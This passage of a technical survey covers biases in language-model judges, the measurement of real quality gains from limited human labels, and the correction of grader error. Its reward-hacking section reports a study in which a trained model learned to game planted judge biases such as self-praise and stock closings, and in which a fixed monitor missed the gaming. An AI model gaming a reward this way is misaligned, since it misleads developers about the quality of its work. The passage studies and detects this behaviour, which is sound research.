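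Gehrmann uses these results to argue that the two research fields should join. The fields use different names for the same methods, build separate benchmarks and repeat each other's mistakes. In a sample of up to 300 papers per field per year, almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to research on reward models and reinforcement learning. Closer contact could help both fields collect better preference data, avoid spurious correlations and test their models properly.

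Gehrmann acknowledges that the argument has limits. A reward model also encodes its developer's policies, such as which requests to refuse, so its score on a general benchmark may be a poor guide to its value elsewhere. The case for sharing methods does not extend to sharing models, because using one model as both reward and check creates metric interference.

### Order, length and family

A judge has position bias if it tends to favour the output in a particular slot. Showing the judge each pair in both orders reveals this bias. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first slot's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B.

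Repeating the same prompt does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first output would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts each time but had position biases of more than 10 points.

Position bias also varies with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on pairs of summaries and found 908 cases where swapping the order changed its verdict. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these and whichever came first in one. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, judges on average favoured the first position instead. When judging relevance, they chose the first position regardless of order in 17.9% of comparisons and the second in 2.9%. The bias was stronger in English than in Urdu or Hindi.

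The newest large models do better on order. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested seven language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They altered prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as adding a fake citation to the worse answer. To separate bias from randomness, they also sent each original prompt twice and computed

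excess = share of verdicts changed by the alteration − share changed by repetition

If swapping the answers changes 12% of verdicts and repetition changes 4%, the excess is 8 points. Swapping hardly affected the 2026 language models.

Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone affected all eight typed decision models in the study and cut a typical one's accuracy from 99% to 42%. These models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models. Their low price makes them attractive for training, which can require millions of verdicts, but a generator could learn to exploit a weakness like this sensitivity to tone.

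Length bias is harder to measure, because a longer answer may be better. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. *PRIMEAPE* compared judges with people and found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B 9.9 points more. Both models were also among the 21. The comparison with people is more useful for checking a generator, because it shows whether the grader rewards length more than readers do.

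The same problem affects tests of own-family preference, where a judge favours outputs from models related to it. If a judge prefers its own family's outputs in 62% of pairs, and people who don't know the source prefer them in 58%, at most 4 percentage points suggest bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses the need to adjust for quality, and cites evidence that judges also favour models that merely behave like them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling an output as the judge's own or another model's also shifts the judge's verdicts, so the judge should not see which system produced an output.

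### Hacking a judge that follows a rubric

Consistent verdicts on ordinary outputs don't show how a judge will perform once a generator is trained against it. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a language model scores each answer against written criteria, and the score becomes the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in such a judge to see when a generator would find them. The reward was

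reward = J + 0.5 × b

J is the ordinary rubric score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 otherwise. Because the researchers recorded J separately, they could see when the total rose but J did not.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on health questions, using Qwen3.5-27B as both judges. Each task had four runs, each rewarding a different feature: particular words, a tone, a format or self-praise. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were the tone run in instruction following and the format run in health, perhaps because the model rarely produced those features by chance.

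The researchers dated the start of hacking to the first step where the bonus had noticeably raised the average reward and the planted feature was common among high-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result. The table compares these dates with estimates from two kinds of detector.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Start of hacking (range) | Odds ratio | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
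|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite or reassuring closing | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 75 | No alert |
| Health | Closing with "feel free" | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 86 | No alert |
| Instructions | Words such as "empower" | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 383 | 283 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 454 | No alert |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 482 | 332 |

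An odds ratio above 1 means that, over the first 60 steps, good answers contained the feature more often than bad ones. Within each task, hacking started sooner when the ratio was higher. The researchers suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good answers, which makes it common enough for the model to exploit. With three runs per task, the evidence is suggestive but not firm.

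Once hacking started, the shortcut usually spread quickly. The three-part format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to write. When prompted directly, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The damage was clear on tests close to the training task. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the model trained without a planted bias scored 33.3 and the self-praising model scored 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model (10.3) and the model trained without a planted bias (8.5). A developer who checked only Arena-Hard would have missed the decline. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also rewards some shortcuts.

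### An agent that compares checkpoints

The two detectors in the table differ in how they read the training log. The fixed monitor is a language model that reads three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judges each step separately. It missed all three health runs, as did a version that also received the scores. A friendly closing looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear in nearly every one.

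The agent can choose which steps to read and can write code to count patterns. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. In successful runs it worked roughly as follows:

1. Compare early, middle and late answers.
2. Propose a shortcut, such as a repeated closing phrase.
3. Count how often the phrase occurs at different steps.
4. Search more closely where the count starts to rise.
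5. Report the starting step with evidence, or report nothing if no proposed shortcut holds up.

With Qwen3.5-plus as its language model, the specialised agent detected hacking in all six runs and was off by an average of 20 steps. General-purpose coding agents also detected it in all six, but their average errors ranged from 33 to 70 steps. The specialised agent cost about 5 cents per run, and the fixed monitor cost about 0.3 cents.

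The paper tested the detectors only on runs where hacking occurred, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Testing them on the two runs without hacking would have been a natural first step. The agent also sometimes found the right time but gave the wrong reason. It described the friendly closings in the first row as padding with "meta-commentary", and a second version, running on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, attributed the self-praise in the health run to a format template. A person should therefore read the evidence before changing the reward. All the planted features leave visible traces in the text, but an invented fact or a subtle mistranslation may not.

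### Explicit rubrics for images

*AutoRubric-T2I* argues that explicit rubrics reduce reward hacking in image generation, because a single preference score can hide the loss of an object behind better lighting. The system learns its rubric from only 256 pairs of images with human preferences. A vision-language model explains why people preferred one image and turns the explanation into general rules. Another scores each image on every rule, and a regression keeps up to 20 rules that best predict people's choices. Pairs that the rubric gets wrong prompt new rules, for ten rounds. The reward is

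R = Σ wⱼ pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked if the image satisfies rule j, and wⱼ is the rule's learned weight.

On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B scored images one at a time, and the rubric raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 62.5%. Most of that gain comes from breaking ties. If each tie counts as half a point, the model already scored 58.0% without the rubric. The preference model HPSv3 scored 59.4% on the same benchmark, but on its own test set it beat the rubric by 74.0% to 63.9%.

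The rubric did better than HPSv3 as a training reward. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on a benchmark of short prompts rose from 65.3 to 68.8 with HPSv3 and to 71.6 with the rubric. When thirty people chose among images from four models for 20 prompts, they picked the rubric-trained model's image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. This is good evidence of a benefit, though 20 prompts is a small sample.

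The evidence about hacking itself is weaker because it consists mainly of sample images and training curves. The planted-bias experiments also show that a written rubric offers no protection if the judge applying it rewards something else.

A flawed rule can also cause problems. One learned rule puts composition and atmosphere above correct text and object counts when an image looks much better overall, which is close to the preference the method was supposed to correct. Because the rubric is explicit, a developer can read this rule and delete it, which isn't possible with the weights inside HPSv3.

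### Qualifying a grader

A developer can find out whether a grader is good enough by testing it on outputs from the optimisation it will have to check:

1. **Collect optimised outputs.** Pair the starting model's outputs with those of a late checkpoint or a large best-of-n selection. Include some whose training scores rose most, and keep a separate random sample to estimate overall error.
2. **Get blind human labels.** Have at least two people judge each pair, with ties allowed. They should not know which model produced which output, or see any scores. Their agreement with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the grader.
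3. **Swap the order.** Run the grader on both orders without system names, and treat a changed verdict as a tie. Repeat some prompts unchanged to measure how much of the change is random.
4. **Add a grader from another family.** It should not be related to the generator, the reward model or the model that wrote any reference outputs. Kocmi and colleagues included language-model judges in the automatic WMT25 ranking partly to offset tuning on metrics, and GPT-4.1 did rank Gemini above Shy-hunyuan-MT where the trained metrics did not.
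5. **Report errors by output type and direction.** A grader that favours the tuned model by mistake is more dangerous than one that makes equal numbers of mistakes both ways.

In this invented example, people had a clear preference in 380 randomly chosen pairs, and the grader agreed with them in 283, or 74%.

| Type of tuned output | Pairs | Grader wrongly prefers tuned | Grader wrongly prefers original | Error rate |
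|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wording | 200 | 18 | 16 | 17% |
| Names or numbers | 80 | 14 | 10 | 30% |
| Much longer than before | 60 | 19 | 2 | 35% |
| New closing remark | 40 | 17 | 1 | 45% |

Although the grader agrees with people on 74% of comparisons, it gives the tuned model 39 more wins than they do. If people were evenly split, it would pick the tuned model in 60% of comparisons. Nearly all of this bias comes from the long outputs and the outputs with a new closing remark.

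The developer could use this grader for ordinary wording and send the last two types to people. Outputs with names or numbers are harder to decide on, because the errors are frequent but fairly balanced. The rate for closing remarks is imprecise, since 40 pairs leave a margin of about 15 points either way. The developer can also use labels from a random sample to correct the overall win rate statistically.

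A test of a grader's reliability applies only to the grader version, prompt and stage of generator training that were tested. A new version of the grader needs a new test. The grader also needs retesting after the generator has trained for longer, because the newer outputs may exploit grader errors that the earlier ones didn't.

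## Measuring the real gain with a limited number of human judgements

A grader that favours the tuned model can still reduce the number of human judgements a developer needs, though it can't replace people. People compare the system's outputs before and after optimisation on a random sample of inputs, and automatic scores on many more inputs then make the estimate of the gain more precise. The human comparison has to be sound, because automatic scores can't correct mistakes in how people judged the outputs.

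### Designing the comparison

Both versions should be run on the same inputs, none of them used in training. Some inputs are harder than others, and subtracting the two scores for each input removes much of that variation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) calculates the benefit of this pairing on six datasets from the WMT translation campaigns. In the three datasets from 2022, giving the two systems different inputs would have raised the variance of the difference in human scores by 128% to 181%, so a developer would have needed more than twice as many judgements for the same precision. In the two datasets from 2023, the increase was only 16% to 18%, because pairing helps only to the extent that the two systems' scores rise and fall together across inputs.

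The same rater should judge all versions of an item, as in the translation study by Kovacs and colleagues, so that the rater's strictness cancels out when one version's score is subtracted from another's. Raters should not know which version is which, since someone who expects the new model to be better may rate it higher for that reason. The developer should also shuffle the order of the versions for each item.

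Raters make random errors too, so it is tempting to have several people judge everything. For a fixed budget this is usually a mistake. If m raters judge each of n items, then

variance of the average difference = (V_item + V_rater / m) / n

Here V_item is how much the true difference varies between items, and V_rater is the variance of one rater's random error. If V_item is 0.6 and V_rater is 0.4, judging 200 items once gives a variance of 0.005, while judging 100 items twice gives 0.008. The developer should therefore have most items judged only once, dividing them among several raters so that one person's taste doesn't decide the result. A second rater should judge only a subset of perhaps 40 items to measure agreement.

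Judgements used to choose a checkpoint should not be reused to measure its gain. The chosen checkpoint's lead in those judgements was probably partly luck, so reusing them would tend to overstate the gain, a bias that fresh judgements avoid.

### Preferences or marked errors

A pairwise preference test is quick and can detect differences too small to change a score on a five-point scale. But a comparison decided by a clumsy phrase counts as much as one decided by an invented fact. The win rate also doesn't show which qualities improved and which got worse. In the Chinese reviews described earlier, selecting translations with MetricX more than halved the fluency penalty but nearly doubled the accuracy penalty.

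Error annotation records such changes. The study of those reviews used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts give each error a severity and a category, such as accuracy or fluency. With the usual weights, the penalty is 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one. Error span annotation (ESA) is cheaper. Annotators still mark errors as minor or major but skip the categories, then give the whole translation a score from 0 to 100.

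MQM is the safer choice when a reward might improve one quality but damage another, if the developer can afford experts. ESA or a preference test with a short list of reasons is a reasonable compromise.

### Judging several versions side by side

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) changes error span annotation so that annotators see several translations of the same document side by side. They still mark errors and score each translation separately, but the scale now has steps of 5 points and written descriptions. For example, a score of 45 to 60 means the main ideas come across but the text needs substantial revision. The guidelines tell annotators to mark invented text as a major error and to give 0 to a translation in the wrong language, two faults that metric-tuned translation models have produced.

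Professional translators tested the method on 97 English–Japanese segments. Each segment had ten translations, one of them human, plus two duplicates to check consistency. The table shows how the number of translations on the screen affected the work. Its last two columns give the average difference, in points out of 100, between two scores for the same translation.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Difference between annotators | Difference for the same annotator |
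|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen, which cut the time by 31% and produced the highest agreement between annotators. They present this as a saving over standard ESA, but the baseline of 77.8 seconds comes from their own version with one translation per screen. In a smaller trial, that version took longer than standard ESA (167 seconds against 151), although annotators agreed more. Annotators also marked fewer errors when they saw several translations at once, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%, so part of the time saved may come from less thorough marking.

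Comparing a system before and after tuning requires only two translations per screen, but in this trial annotators were least consistent with their own scores when they saw two at a time. The developer could add a third, such as a human translation or one from an earlier checkpoint.

A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by about half a point on average. This could slightly exaggerate a real difference between two versions, but it shouldn't create a difference between equally good ones. Random disagreement between annotators is a much bigger problem. Two annotators' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average, even with three translations on the screen, while the two best systems' averages differed by only 0.6 points (83.2 and 82.6). Confirming a small gain therefore takes many judgements, so developers would like to use metric scores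 as well.

### Adding metric scores without adding their bias

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few human labels with many automatic predictions. Gao and colleagues adapted it to the comparison of two systems. For each input, let h be the human score of the new output minus that of the old one, and let f be the same difference in metric scores. People label L inputs, and another U inputs have only metric scores. The estimate of the real gain is

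gain = λ × mean(f, unlabelled) + [mean(h, labelled) − λ × mean(f, labelled)]

The weight λ sets how much the metric counts. At λ = 0 only the human judgements matter.

If the metric overrates the new system by half a point on average, the first term is too high by 0.5λ. The labelled items come from the same population, so the metric has the same average bias there, and the bracket subtracts the same 0.5λ on average. For any weight chosen in advance, the metric's bias cancels on average, however large it is. The human and metric scores also don't need to be on the same scale.

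Rearranging the formula shows what the metric contributes:

gain = mean(h, labelled) + λ × [mean(f, unlabelled) − mean(f, labelled)]

The method uses the metric only to correct for an unlucky sample. If the new system happens to do worse than usual by the metric on the labelled inputs, the method slightly raises the estimate from human judgements.

The weight that minimises the variance is

λ* = Cov(h, f) / [(1 + L/U) × Var(f)]

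and the variance is then

(Var(h) / L) × [1 − ρ² × U / (L + U)]

where ρ is the correlation between h and f. The stronger the correlation, the more precise the estimate. With no correlation, the best weight is zero and the result is the human average.

### An example with a false gain

In this invented example, people compare a system's outputs for 200 inputs from before and after tuning. The mean human difference is −0.10, so they slightly prefer the old outputs, but the metric difference on the same inputs is +0.80. On 5,000 other inputs without human judgements, the metric difference is +0.85.

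With a weight of 0.2, the estimate is

0.2 × 0.85 + (−0.10 − 0.2 × 0.80) = 0.17 − 0.26 = −0.09

Suppose the human differences have a standard deviation of 1, the metric differences have a standard deviation of about 2.4, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Then the best weight is 0.2, and the 95% interval is about ±0.12, or from −0.21 to +0.03. The comparison shows no gain and makes a gain larger than 0.03 unlikely.

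| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metric alone, on its own scale | +0.85 | ±0.07 |
| People alone (weight 0) | −0.10 | ±0.14 |
| Combined, weight 0.2 | −0.09 | ±0.12 |
| Combined, weight 1 | −0.05 | ±0.30 |

The metric alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval only covers uncertainty in the average metric difference and leaves out any gap between the metric and human judgement. A weight of 1 keeps the estimate unbiased but makes it less than half as precise as the human judgements alone, so a poorly chosen weight can be worse than leaving the metric out.

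Without the metric scores, an interval of ±0.12 would require about 263 human judgements, so adding the scores here saves about 63. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many judgements.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on the WMT data by treating each dataset as the whole population. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 items with human scores and 800 without, then compared the estimates with the true difference in human scores. GEMBA, a language model prompted to judge translations, gave very narrow 95% intervals when used alone, but these contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA's scores with the human scores gave intervals that contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. In separate tests with MetricX, the combined method detected real differences modestly more often than human scores alone.

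### How many judgements a metric saves

When there are far more unlabelled items than labelled ones, the share of human judgements saved is simply ρ². The prediction-powered saving ratio averages this over all pairs of systems in a dataset:

saving ratio = average over pairs of systems of [correlation(h, f)]²

A ratio of 0.15 means the developer needs about 15% fewer human judgements for the same precision. Squaring removes the sign, so even a metric whose scores tend to run opposite to human judgements can reduce the number needed, if it is given a negative weight. The table shows the best metric in each WMT dataset, with BLEU for comparison.

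| Dataset | Best metric | Its saving ratio | BLEU's saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 0.155 | 0.013 |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 0.135 | 0.014 |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET | 0.093 | 0.005 |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 0.186 | 0.003 |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.101 | 0.016 |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX | 0.124 | 0.043 |

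Even the best metrics saved only 9% to 19% of the judgements. At those rates, 200 human judgements with metric scores are about as informative as 221 to 246 without them. The correlation of 0.5 in the invented example, which would save about 25%, is therefore optimistic for translation.

Savings are small partly because the method needs the metric to predict the difference in score between two outputs for the same input, and metrics predict individual scores better. In the Czech–Ukrainian data, the average correlation across all metrics and pairs of systems was 0.43 for individual scores and 0.25 for differences, so an estimate of the saving based on a published segment-level correlation can be much too high. A metric that ranks whole systems well does not necessarily give a large saving either. In the Chinese–English data, one version of MetricX had the highest system-level correlation with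 human scores, 0.98, but ranked eighth by saving ratio.

Gao and colleagues did not look separately at systems tuned on the metric in question. For those systems, the metric probably saves even fewer human judgements, because tuning raises metric scores in ways that people don't notice, which can weaken the metric's correlation with human judgement. A held-out metric of a different kind may save more judgements than the training metric. The developer can compare candidate metrics on a small pilot sample before the main study.

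### Why the labels must come from the tuned system

The bias cancels only if the metric makes the same average error on the labelled and unlabelled items. Old labels don't meet this condition, since optimisation changes the metric's errors. In the invented example, the developer might save money by reusing 200 labels from a comparison of two earlier versions, neither of them tuned on the metric. If the mean human difference there was +0.05 and the metric difference +0.10, the estimate becomes

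0.17 + (0.05 − 0.02) = +0.20

With the same interval of ±0.12, this looks like a clear gain, although people who compared the actual outputs slightly preferred the old ones. The old labels measure the metric's error before tuning, so they can't correct for the error that tuning added.

The labelled inputs must also be a random sample of all the inputs, not the ones whose scores rose most. If the developer trains the system further, the new outputs need new labels.

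### Small samples and estimated weights

In practice the developer doesn't know the best weight and estimates it from the labelled items. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects precision in *No Free Lunch*. Adding the metric never makes the estimate less precise if the best weight is known. When the weight has to be estimated, that guarantee holds only as the number of labels becomes very large, but developers most want the method when labels are scarce.

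For normally distributed data with unlimited unlabelled items, adding the metric helps only if

|ρ| > 1 / √(n − 2)

where n is the number of labelled items. With 20 labels the correlation has to exceed 0.24, and with 200 it has to exceed 0.07. In the WMT data, the average strength of the correlation over all metrics and pairs of systems was between 0.17 and 0.25, depending on the dataset. A typical metric would therefore barely help with 20 labels, or would do slight harm.

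Using the same labels to set the weight and to estimate the gain causes two more problems. The estimate is slightly biased unless the data are normally distributed, though the bias shrinks as n grows. The usual interval formula also treats the estimated weight as known, so it always gives a narrower interval than the human labels alone, even when the estimate is less precise. In a test on protein data, where the correlation was 0.81, nominal 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time.

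Cross-fitting avoids the bias and makes the intervals more trustworthy:

1. Split the labelled items into two halves at random.
2. Estimate the weight on one half and use it to estimate the gain on the other.
3. Swap the halves and repeat.
4. Average the two estimates.

Each weight now comes from half as many labels, so the correlation has to be higher, above 1 / √(n/2 − 2) for normal data. This threshold is 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 200. In the experiments by Mani and colleagues, estimates that reused the labels tended to have smaller errors than cross-fitted ones, but their intervals were less reliable. For a developer deciding whether a gain is real, a reliable interval matters more than a smaller error.

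Small samples also cause false discoveries. Gao and colleagues simulated pairs of systems with no real difference, using 20 labelled items and tests that should report a gain 5% of the time. The standard prediction-powered test reported a gain in 7% to 12% of cases. A permutation test that recalculated the weight and the estimate after every random swap of the systems' scores stayed at about 5%. This test assumes that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average, and it misses more real gains than the standard test, especially when there are few labels.

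The simplest protection is to fix the weight from a pilot sample and leave those labels out of the final estimate. A developer with only a few dozen labels loses little by reporting the human result alone.

### Graders that answer yes or no

Some graders only judge whether an output is acceptable. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, estimates the true share of acceptable outputs from the grader's answers:

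true share = (share of yes answers − a) / (b − a)

Here a is the share of unacceptable outputs that the grader accepts, and b is the share of acceptable outputs that it accepts. The developer estimates both from human labels.

In an invented case, a grader accepts 77% of a captioner's outputs before tuning and 84% after it. Human labels show that it accepts 95% of good captions from both versions. It accepts only 5% of the old model's bad captions but 40% of the new model's, because the new model has learned a style that the grader overrates. The corrected shares are

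before: (0.77 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.80
after: (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.80

The apparent gain of 7 points disappears. If the developer had used the old model's error rates for both versions, the corrected gain would have been almost 8 points, so each version needs its own labels. The correction also becomes unstable when a and b are close, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimated rates. An interval for the gain must include the uncertainty in a and b as well as in the share of yes answers.
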